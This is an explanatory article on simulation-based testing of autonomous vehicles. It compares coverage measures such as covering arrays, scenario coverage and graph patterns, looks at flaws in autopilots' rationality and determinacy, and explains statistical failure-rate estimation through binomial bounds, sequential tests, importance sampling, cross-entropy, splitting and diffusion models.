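If 1,000 new states raise coverage from 0.280 to 0.281, coverage is growing by one millionth per state, and the tester may decide to stop. But growth also stalls when the search is stuck. For example, a region of states may be reachable only if the pedestrian turns back at one particular moment. If the search has not generated this behavior, coverage will barely grow even though that region remains untested.

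### Covering arrays

Distances have little meaning for choices such as the colour of a car. For these, testers can require that the tests include every combination of a few factors at a time. Suppose that fog, a dark coat and a wet road can each be present or absent. There are eight combinations in all, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Test | Fog | Dark coat | Wet road |
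|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, which makes the list a covering array of strength 2. If fog and a dark coat together make the car fail to detect the pedestrian, test 4 will reveal it. If the failure happens only when the road is also wet, all four tests will pass. An array of strength 3 would catch that fault, but for three factors it is the full list of eight combinations.

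*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to reveal more than 90% of software failures. Those studies examined ordinary software, and a neural network that processes images may depend on more factors at once. The paper's own tool, Sim-ATAV, uses a covering array to choose where to start searching for failures.

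One study tested a simulated car that detects objects with a neural network and a single camera. The car drives between parked vehicles while a pedestrian crosses in front of it and then turns back. The tests vary thirteen discrete factors: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. They also vary three continuous factors: the starting positions of the tested car and one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed. With four levels for each continuous factor, there are 31.25 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs of values.

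Sim-ATAV runs these 47 tests and picks the one whose robustness is closest to zero. It keeps that test's colours, models and fog setting, and uses simulated annealing to vary the three continuous factors. After at most 50 simulations it moves to the next most promising test. In one case, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered away in time. Simulated annealing then changed the positions and the walking speed until the same detection failure led to a collision.

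Because collisions were easy to cause in this scenario, Tuncali and colleagues searched for borderline cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something. They ran 20 trials of each of three methods, with 200 simulations per trial. On average, the covering array with simulated annealing came closest to the borderline, followed by the covering array with random values for the continuous factors, and then purely random testing.

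The result supports combining the two techniques, but it doesn't show that covering every pair helped. Both versions with a covering array also concentrated on the most promising of their first 47 tests, which purely random testing did not do. A fairer comparison would start with 47 random tests and then apply the same search. Covering every combination of three factors would also have taken up much of the budget, because several factors have five values and it would need at least 125 tests.

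### Scenario, situation and requirement coverage

Engineers can also measure coverage in terms of what happens on the road. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, distinguishes three criteria:

- **Scenario coverage** measures how many different scenarios the tests include, where a scenario develops over time, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead of a car.
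- **Situation coverage** measures how many different sets of circumstances the car has faced at single moments, such as a pedestrian on the kerb while another car approaches from the left.
- **Requirement coverage** measures how many of the requirements the tests have checked.

Requirement coverage can mislead if it includes vacuous passes, so a requirement with a condition should count as covered only if the condition occurred. The simulator can also limit this coverage, as it did for Sun and colleagues, whose maps lacked features that many traffic rules involve.

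Scenario coverage needs a list of scenarios and a way to recognise them. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list from a large American study of human driving, which classifies conflicts by how the road users' paths meet. It keeps the 68 types that involve more than one vehicle, such as turning across another vehicle's path. Its data are 90,000 short recordings from self-driving vehicles operated by Nuro.

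A vision-language model can recognise these conflicts from video frames, but it takes 69.4 seconds per recording. SCOUT, a smaller network trained to reproduce that model's labels, takes only 7.3 seconds because it uses the internal representation that the car's perception software has already computed. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, is 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for the larger model. A mostly automated program designed by experts produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with that program more than with human judgement.

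False alarms are the more serious error when the goal is coverage. If SCOUT wrongly labels a rare conflict as present, a tester may count it as covered although no test has included it. On average, about 18% of its positive labels were wrong.

Other measures don't depend on named conflicts. Yildiz and colleagues describe PhysCov, a 2023 measure that combines the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor readings to estimate which part of the surroundings can affect it during a drive. At the crossing, a car parked 200 metres behind the tested vehicle would matter much less than a pedestrian within the vehicle's stopping distance. Yildiz and colleagues also mention GUARD, which uses Gaussian processes to divide a scenario's range of values into regions, much as Part-X does.

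In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented each moment of traffic as a graph. Each road user was a node, and edges showed who was following whom, who was in a neighbouring lane and who was driving in the opposite direction. They defined 18 common patterns, such as one vehicle following another with a third alongside, and searched the traffic graphs for each one. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users belonged to none of them.

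They used the patterns to compare 2,050 simulated scenes with 17,000 scenes recorded in American cities. They generated the simulated scenes with their own traffic script for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, one following the other | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A vehicle leaving its lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

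The script produced many simple following situations and few complicated junctions. Even where a pattern occurred in both data sets, some speeds common on real roads were almost absent from the simulation. A tester can use these gaps to decide what to simulate next. But the comparison can only reveal gaps in situations that were recorded, and a rare danger may be absent from both data sets. Neither this study nor the one on SCOUT tested whether filling the gaps reveals more failures.

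### Coverage-driven verification of robots

Chip designers have long used coverage to direct their testing, an approach known as coverage-driven verification. Dejanira Araiza-Illan, Kerstin Eder and colleagues applied it to the code of robots that interact with people. Their testbench generates a sequence of events, feeds it to the robot's code in simulation, checks the response and records what the test covered. Engineers then look for gaps in the record and generate tests to fill them.

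When testing a robot that hands an object to a person, a random generator may make the person reach out before the robot has picked anything up, so the robot's code for releasing the object never runs. Constraints on the random choices can prevent some of these useless tests. Model-based test generation can produce a complete handover by following a path through the states of a task model.

Belief-desire-intention agents can also generate such tests. Each agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. In the handover, the agent plays the person. If it believes the robot is ready, it reaches for the object. If something else attracts its attention, it may adopt another plan and look away halfway through. The tester can produce different tests by changing the agent's beliefs, without writing out each sequence of actions.

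Franco-Vivo cites research on human-robot interaction that used reinforcement learning to choose how to explore the agents' behaviour. The resulting tests executed more of the robot's code than tests generated from a conventional state-machine model. In the same research, combining constrained random tests with model-based ones achieved full coverage. Random tests are easy to produce in large numbers, while model-based tests can reach code that needs a particular sequence of events.

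Franco-Vivo's experiment used simulated pedestrians beside a straight road 99 metres long. Some walked at random, some crossed when the car came close, and others used reinforcement learning or planned ahead. A test ended as soon as a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Each arrangement of one to five pedestrians ran for five sets of 100 tests.

When there were few pedestrians, the ones that made better decisions covered fewer situations. They stepped into the car's path sooner, so their tests ended earlier and included fewer other situations. A tester who compared the pedestrians by situation coverage alone would therefore have preferred the ones that produced fewer useful tests. Scenario coverage added no information beyond situation coverage in this experiment.

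### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Software engineers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests execute. *Automated Testing of Robotic and Cyberphysical Systems* (Afzal, 2021) gives several reasons why this works badly for robots. A robot may get stuck in a corner because nobody wrote code for that situation, and no measure of the existing code can reveal what is missing. A robot's control loop also runs many times a second, so almost any test executes most of its lines. And a faulty line often has no visible effect until a particular physical condition occurs. Neuron coverage, which counts the units that tests activate in a neural network, applies the idea of code coverage to learned components.

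Afzal checked these arguments on the navigation software of TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using 16 test scenarios and 200 faulty versions of the software. Each faulty version had one small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus. A good test should make the robot behave differently when the software is faulty. Because the robot's behaviour varied even without a fault, Afzal ran each scenario 20 times on the original software and eight times on each faulty version, then compared the two sets of runs statistically.

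The study concluded that coverage measures are generally poor indicators of a test's quality. The reference measure has some noise because it includes two statistical comparisons, each with a 5% threshold, so up to about 10% of changes with no real effect could appear as detected faults. This noise would weaken any measured link between coverage and fault detection, but it seems unlikely to explain the absence of a strong one.

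Cui and colleagues compared coverage with failure-finding more directly while evaluating WM-Cov, their method for judging tests in simulators that generate the surroundings during the run. They started with 1,219 recorded events from a traffic simulation. Only 230 were real failures of the driving software, and another 299 were dangerous but not failures. The other 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken connection in the map. Several methods then selected 100 events each:

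| Selection method | Coverage | Real failures | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

A random selection contains about 19 real failures on average, so selecting for coverage was no better than chance. Selecting for risk found only real failures but covered a narrow range of events. WM-Cov achieved both goals because it rewards coverage and risk together and penalises artefacts. However, it chose from past events that Cui and colleagues had already scored for risk and validity, and a tester deciding which simulation to run next has no such scores.

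WM-Cov separates three kinds of coverage. If a tester requests ten conditions, such as rain at night with a pedestrian, and eight appear in the simulations, requested-to-realised coverage is 80%. If only six appear in runs without artefacts, valid coverage is 60%. Testing can stop when recent runs have added almost no valid coverage and no new kind of failure, the estimate of the failure probability is precise enough, no required condition is missing, and the share of artefacts is low.

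On a set of events that Cui and colleagues constructed, this rule stopped WM-Cov after 66 runs. Selecting for coverage alone took 109 runs and reached a higher final coverage, but included artefacts. Like the growth measure, the rule can stop too early if the simulator keeps producing the same kinds of events. It also depends on deciding when two failures are the same. When Cui and colleagues re-examined 141 events, they confirmed every artefact, but only 41% of all labels matched, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates.

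### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Some test results reveal nothing about the car, but coverage still counts those tests as informative. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of uninformative result: false rejections, in which the car fails a test it could not have passed, and false acceptances, in which it passes a test that required no skill.

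False rejections are common when the tester controls the other vehicles. Li and colleagues collected these figures from several studies:

| Source of the tests | Accidents | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |

The number of accidents can also exaggerate how many faults a method has found. The generator DoppelTest produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The others differed from these four in details that should not have affected the tested car.

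A test of merging onto a main road can produce a false acceptance. The tested car and a vehicle on the main road approach the merge point at the same speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at the same time. If one starts 40 metres away and the other 60, they miss each other even if the tested car ignores the other vehicle. The test still adds to coverage and counts as a pass, but it gives no evidence that the car responds to other vehicles.

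Li and colleagues therefore count a test as relevant only if a car that kept its speed would fail it. They also require more than safety, because a car that never moves avoids most collisions. To prevent false rejections, they test the car in situations where it must give way and the other vehicles obey the traffic rules and leave it at least one safe option.

Their standard for a fair test assumes normal operating conditions, in which other road users obey the law. If another driver runs a stop sign and causes a crash, they don't count the crash as a failure of the tested car. This standard seems too strict, because a car can sometimes avoid a collision even when another road user breaks the law. In one recording that Yildiz and colleagues describe, a motorcyclist ran a red light in front of a self-driving vehicle, and both stopped in time. A test based on that event would be fair in the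 sense that matters to an engineer, because a safe response existed.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Even when every test is fair, the tester has to draw conclusions about situations between the tests. Li and colleagues argue that drawing these conclusions relies on two assumptions, which they call rationality and determinacy, and that most current driving software violates both.

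An autopilot, here meaning the software that drives the car, is called rational if passing a hard test means that it will also pass easier ones. One test counts as at least as hard as another if every way of driving safely through it would also be safe in the other.

At a merge, this definition leads to a hardest test. A vehicle approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and another stands still beyond the merge point. The tested car can go first only if it reaches the merge point before the approaching vehicle and can then stop behind the stationary one. Suppose the speed limit is 15 metres per second, and the tested car needs 4 seconds to reach the merge point, arrives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The approaching vehicle must then start at least 60 metres before the merge point, and the stationary one must be at least 10 metres beyond it. A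 rational autopilot that goes first safely at these minimum distances will also be safe at larger ones, such as 80 and 20 metres, so the larger distances don't need separate tests.

Li and colleagues tested eight publicly available autopilots at merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. Four of them, Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL, are made of separate modules. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight passed a test and then had a safety failure in an easier one:

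| Autopilot | Situation | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser | lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE | junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | merge | 4.9% |

Apollo also had the opposite problem, waiting in 12.7% of the merge tests although the conditions for going first were good. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point, but when the researchers added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, which should not have mattered, it waited for both.

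A much more common failure occurred close to the limit, where the autopilot decided to go although it no longer had enough time. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the autopilots failed this way in 47.5% to 71.5% of the tests. The tests concentrated on difficult distances, so these figures are not accident rates. The failures are consistent with rationality because they occurred in hard cases. The method found many more failures near the limit than elsewhere, which supports testing there.

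### Starting in the middle of a manoeuvre

The other assumption, determinacy, is that an autopilot which completes a manoeuvre safely will also do so when started from any state along the way. A car that brakes safely from 30 metres per second passes through 27.5 metres per second as it slows down. A tester may then also consider braking from 27.5 covered, for the distance at which the car reached that speed.

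This conclusion is correct when the car brakes at a constant rate. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. It slows to 27.5 metres per second in the first 14.4 metres and stops in the remaining 75.6 metres, the same distance it would need if it had started at 27.5 metres per second. The same is true of every manoeuvre if the autopilot computes each movement only from the current state of the car and its surroundings.

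An autopilot is consistent if it behaves the same whether a test starts in a given state or reaches that state during driving. Of the eight autopilots tested, only LGSVL's was consistent when braking, and none was consistent when accelerating. When Apollo started at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26.0 metres more to stop from that speed than when it had started at 30 and slowed to 27.5. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed a junction safely ahead of another vehicle. When a new test started from a state it had passed through, at 6.3 metres per second and with the other vehicle 20.75 metres away, it accelerated less and collided.

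Determinacy is different from repeatability. An autopilot could respond identically each time a test is repeated and still behave differently when the test starts halfway through. Afzal's robot had a more basic problem, since identical tests gave different results.

For state coverage, the rationality results mean that a car that passes through a state safely may not be safe when it starts there. The results are also a problem for dispersion and star discrepancy. Small gaps between tests are reassuring only if the car behaves similarly in similar situations, and an autopilot that fails a few per cent of easier tests can fail inside a small gap.

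### How far the objection reaches

The objection applies when a tester treats a pass as evidence about situations the tests did not include. It doesn't affect counterexamples, because a violation is real whatever the system does in other tests. Estimating a failure probability from randomly drawn runs doesn't require either assumption.

Some of the inconsistent results may be due to chance. An autopilot that fails 5% of the time at random will occasionally pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Repeating both tests would show whether the easier one really is more dangerous for that autopilot, which would help an engineer find the cause. It wouldn't justify the assumption, though, because a single pass is weak evidence whether or not chance explains the results.

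The braking differences may partly come from how the tests begin. Driving software often stores earlier observations and plans, so a car that has slowed to 27.5 metres per second is not in the same internal state as one that has just started a test at that speed. A car on a real road always has such a history. Testers could let the software run for a few seconds before the difficult part of the test and see how much of the difference remains. If the stored information explains the difference, a full description of the state has to include it, but a black-box tester cannot see or set it.

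Safety failures in easier tests made up at most 7.3% of the tests in any one situation, so one could also argue that the assumptions hold most of the time. That may be good enough for deciding where to test next, but it is far from enough for the reliability that Li and colleagues consider necessary, about one failure in 100 million hours of driving.

They propose designing autopilots that satisfy both assumptions. Testers could then start each manoeuvre from the greatest distance at which it applies and use only the hardest surroundings. If braking and acceleration also change steadily with speed, a few starting speeds are enough. Suppose the car passes the hardest tests at 10 and 12 metres per second. At any speed in between, it can go first if the approaching vehicle is as far away as the slower start requires and the stationary vehicle is as far away as the faster start requires. Testers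 can then calculate what share of the safe situations these tests cover, and test more speeds to increase that share.

So far this method applies only to encounters with one approaching vehicle and one vehicle ahead. Li and colleagues say traditional design could in theory make an autopilot rational, but they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee that an end-to-end AI system is rational. Four of the five autopilots that failed easier tests were end-to-end systems.

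## Estimating how often the system fails

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of a commercial self-driving truck. They ran three sets of simulations with the same truck software and the same kind of cut-in, changing only the method that picked the errors in the truck's perception of the other vehicle's position. The truck hit the vehicle in 94.6% of runs when adaptive stress testing picked the errors, in about 3% when a generative model picked them, and in none when they were 2,000 random draws from an assumed noise model.

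The 94.6% measures how good the search was at causing collisions, so it isn't a crash rate. Similarly, if an optimiser finds no violation in 1,500 runs, those runs don't count as 1,500 independent passes, because each test depended on earlier ones and all of them may lie in the same harmless region.

A single counterexample also doesn't show how often a failure occurs. The violation at the crossing, in which sensor noise briefly hid the pedestrian, would produce the same trace whether it happened weekly or once in a million years. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of those faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

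### A probability under stated conditions

The failure probability depends on p, the model of how likely each test case is in real use. Software engineers call such a model an operational profile. The operational design domain lists the conditions in which a car is meant to work, and the profile adds how often each one occurs. If the scenarios don't overlap, Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability per scenario as a sum:

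failure probability = Σ (share of scenario i in real driving) × (failure probability within scenario i)

Suppose 2% of a car's scenarios are pedestrian crossings, where it fails 1 time in 1,000, and 5% are merges, where it fails 1 time in 10,000. If it never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate is 0.00002 + 0.000005, or 25 failures per million scenarios. In a city where crossings make up 10% of scenarios, the same software fails about 105 times per million.

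### How many passing runs are enough

The simplest estimate draws N test cases independently from p and divides the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is P, the chance that all N runs pass is (1 − P)ᴺ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough passes that such a system would produce them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 29,956

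At 24 seconds per run, this takes a little over eight days on one machine.

Corso and colleagues quote a different bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for the case in which no run has failed:

2 · exp(−2 · N · 0.0001²) ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ 184 million

That would take 140 years. Both calculations are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, including those with the largest possible variance, 0.25. A pass-or-fail result with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a variance of only about 0.0001, and only the exact calculation uses this information. The gap widens for rarer failures, because a threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many runs by the exact bound and a hundred times as many by Hoeffding's. There is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for independent pass-or-fail runs.

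Even the exact bound becomes impractical for very safe systems. Showing that a system meets the earlier target of one failure in 100 million hours of driving would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a given level. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the relative error of plain sampling as roughly √((1 − P)/(N·P)), where P is the failure rate and N is the number of runs. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about a million runs.

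### Deciding while the tests are running

If one run fails, the exact binomial bound requires about 47,400 runs in total to support the same claim. But if a tester plans 30,000 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has a second chance to pass.

A sequential test avoids this problem by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Statistical model checking applies such tests to formal properties: a monitor judges randomly drawn traces, and a statistical test decides whether the failure probability is acceptable. The best-known rule, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, compares two rates. Suppose 1 in 100,000 is acceptable, 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and the tester tolerates a 5% chance of error either way. The test keeps a running score:

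- Each failure adds ln(10) ≈ 2.3, because it is ten times as likely at the unacceptable rate.
- Each pass subtracts about 0.00009, because it is slightly more likely at the acceptable rate.
- At −2.94 the test stops and accepts the system. At +2.94 it stops and rejects it.

A system with no failures passes after about 32,700 runs, and one early failure raises this to about 58,300. The test rejects a system that fails twice in the first 18,400 runs, so testing a bad system takes little simulation time. A system whose true failure rate lies between the two limits can either pass or be rejected.

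All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and the system stays the same. If engineers fix a fault halfway through, the earlier passes came from an earlier version of the software.

### Weighting runs from a different distribution

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q:

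P = Σ p(**x**) · fail(**x**) = Σ q(**x**) · [p(**x**)/q(**x**)] · fail(**x**)

Here fail(**x**) is 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass, and for continuous disturbances an integral replaces the sum. The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so the tester estimates it by adding the weights p(**x**)/q(**x**) of the failing runs and dividing by the total number of runs. A failure that is 400 times as likely under q as under p has a weight of 1/400.

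Suppose only three kinds of run can occur at the crossing:

| Run | p | Outcome | q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks normally | 0.9989 | pass | 0.5 | about 2 |
| Pedestrian runs out | 0.001 | violation | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| Sensors miss the pedestrian | 0.0001 | violation | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The true failure probability is 0.0011. Of 1,000 runs drawn from q, about 400 are of the second kind and 100 of the third. Half the runs fail, but their weights add up to 400 × 0.0025 + 100 × 0.001 = 1.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0011. The typical error is about 3% of the true value. With 1,000 runs drawn from p, it would be about 95%, and one in three such sets of runs would contain no failures.

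The ideal q contains only failures, in their true proportions:

q\*(**x**) = p(**x**) · fail(**x**) / P

In the example, this distribution produces the running pedestrian ten times out of eleven and the sensor fault once. Every run then has a weight of 0.0011, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution for a black box, because its formula contains P, the number the tester wants to find. In practice, testers try to approximate the distribution.

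A poorly chosen q can make the estimate very inaccurate. Suppose the tester suspects the sensors and gives the sensor fault a probability of 0.5, but the running pedestrian only 0.0001. In a batch of 1,000 runs, about 500 fail, each with a weight of 0.0002. In about nine out of ten batches, no pedestrian runs out and the estimate is about 0.0001, eleven times too low. In most of the others, a pedestrian runs out in one run, which has a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 0.01, nine times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many batches, but the tester usually runs only one.

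*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage. Corso and colleagues recommend treating large weights as a warning sign, but in nine out of ten cases here the large weight never appears, so the tester sees 500 failures that agree closely with one another. If q gives the running pedestrian zero probability, more runs will never correct the estimate.

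One safeguard is to draw some runs from p itself. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw each run from a failure-seeking distribution with probability α and from p otherwise. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half. With the bad q above, this prevents the wild overestimates, but a set of 1,000 runs would still contain no running pedestrian 58% of the time and so would miss that failure.

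The cap also makes a confidence bound possible. The binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted runs, because they are no longer simple passes and failures. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β,

P ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β)/N) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V the variance of the weighted results and W the cap. With W = 2, a tester who sees no failures needs about 172,000 runs to get this bound below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, almost six times as many as with plain sampling. The weighted bound is more useful when failures do occur and the tester wants a precise figure. In a cruise-control test, it approached the true probability roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the binomial bound improved with 1/√N.

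### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for a good q within a chosen family, such as bell-shaped distributions:

1. Start with a q close to p.
2. Draw a batch of test cases from q and simulate them.
3. Find the runs with the lowest robustness, usually the worst 1% to 20%, and temporarily treat them as failures. If more runs than that are real failures, use all the real ones.
4. Weight these runs by p/q and fit a new q to them. For a bell curve, this means taking their weighted average and spread.
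5. Repeat from step 2 until the temporary threshold reaches the real one. Then draw a fresh sample from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate.

The threshold has to move because the first batch may contain no failures. At the crossing, the first round might use runs with gaps under 6 metres, the next might use runs with gaps under 3 metres, and a later one might use actual violations.

The final q is limited by the family of distributions it is chosen from. A single bell curve, for example, can't represent two separate kinds of failure without also covering the safe runs between them. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested the cross-entropy method on a car that receives noisy measurements of another vehicle at a junction. In one of four situations, they used 707 million plain simulations to establish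 a true failure rate of 1.45 per million. The cross-entropy method produced no failures in that situation, which they attribute to the bell curve because the real failures were widely scattered.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one run in ten comes within 9 metres of the pedestrian, one in ten of those within 6, one in ten of those within 3, and one in ten of those within 1, then the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The algorithm estimates each fraction in turn:

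1. Simulate N test cases drawn from p.
2. Keep the worst tenth, and note the robustness that separates them from the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N test cases again.
4. Change each copy at random in several small steps. Accept or reject the steps so that likely test cases under p remain more common, and reject any step that takes the robustness back above the last threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches a violation, then multiply the fractions.

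With 1,000 test cases and ten random steps per copy, four levels take 31,000 simulations. If the steps make the copies independent, the typical error is about 19%, compared with 57% for plain sampling with the same number of runs. In practice the copies often stay similar to their parents, which makes the error larger. The method can also miss an entire type of failure by discarding the relevant test cases at the first level. For example, if a car stops far from most pedestrians but sometimes fails to detect one, there may be no sign of danger until the final seconds, and the algorithm will discard the test cases closest to that failure.

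Corso and colleagues write that splitting handles high-dimensional problems better than the cross-entropy method does. Structural reliability engineers use the same idea, which they call subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, practitioners already use similar techniques but consider large scenario spaces a key limitation.

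### Speed-ups on simulated highways

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test complete driving systems among five other vehicles on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway. They trained neural networks to imitate recorded human drivers and varied the networks' weights along with the starting positions and speeds, about 500 numbers in all. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set limit. In scenarios drawn from the final sampling distribution q, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

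They report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with plain sampling. They also claim a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing, but this includes the gain from simulating faster than real time. Precision improved less. For the rarest events of a car that steered by laser scanner, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9, while plain sampling gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1. For events about a hundred times more common, the two methods had almost equal standard errors.

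These figures exclude the 500,000 runs used to train q for this car. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million for the rarest events, half that of the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method did better on a second car, which also used a camera. Training took only 20,000 runs, and the standard error for the rarest events was 18 per million instead of 46.

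Weights become unstable in long runs with many disturbances because a run's weight is the product of p/q over its time steps. If q is only 10% lower than p at each of 100 steps, the weight is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. Steps where q equals p contribute a factor of 1, so *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) lets the other vehicles drive naturally most of the time and changes their behaviour only at selected moments.

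A successor from 2023, dense reinforcement learning, trains a neural network to decide when and how to intervene. Most moments on a highway are uneventful and mainly add noise to the training, so the method removes them and connects the critical moments directly. In one experiment, it removed 99.3% of the time steps. The reward is highest when the weighted estimate varies least, so the network learns to make the estimate precise rather than just cause crashes.

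| Setting | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with dense reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 |

Each row gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The speed-up is about 2,000-fold in simulation and 100,000-fold on the track. These figures are relative to plain sampling, and would probably be smaller relative to splitting or the cross-entropy method. The counts also leave out the simulation needed to train the network. But the highway network also worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000-fold, so testers can use one trained network for several systems.

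In one failed variant, training produced a bad q. The network learned from tests that its own latest version had chosen, and crashes became more frequent as it trained. This looked like progress, but the weighted estimate was below the true crash rate.

### Sampling failures with diffusion models

Diffusion models can represent much more complicated distributions than a bell curve. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate a whole sequence of disturbances for a requested level of robustness. As in the cross-entropy method, each round simulates a batch, lowers the robustness threshold and retrains the model on the runs below it. The table compares the results on two problems after 100,000 simulations per method. The last column gives the share of true failures with a generated failure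 nearby.

| Problem | Method | Generated runs that fail | True failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 disturbance values | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground avoidance, 1,200 disturbance values | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

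Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail most often, but nearly always in the same way. To check the coverage, Delecki and colleagues needed failures from plain sampling, which for the lander took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

To calculate a failure probability from these runs, a tester would have to weight each one by p/q, and q is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The training procedure doesn't weight the runs either, so the generated failures may not occur in the right proportions. The paper's failure probabilities, such as 5.6 in 10 million for the lander, all come from plain sampling, and for now the method mainly shows what the failures look like.

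In the truck tests, the diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs, four of which no braking could have prevented. Finding each collision cost about 52 cents of computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing, but the diffusion model's collisions required much more probable sensor errors. None of the 2,000 random runs produced a collision, so the failure rate under the assumed noise is at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The true rate could also be a tenth of that, or zero.

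### Errors in the model of traffic

All these methods assume that p is right. In the three-row example, suppose pedestrians run out three times as often as in the model. The true failure probability is then 0.0031 instead of 0.0011, so an estimate with a statistical error of 3% is still too low by a factor of almost three. More simulation reduces the statistical error but not the error caused by p.

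Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation, partly because testers concentrate on difficult scenarios, often without specifying how frequent they are. Even full coverage then leaves the remaining risk unknown and gives testers no principled point at which to stop.

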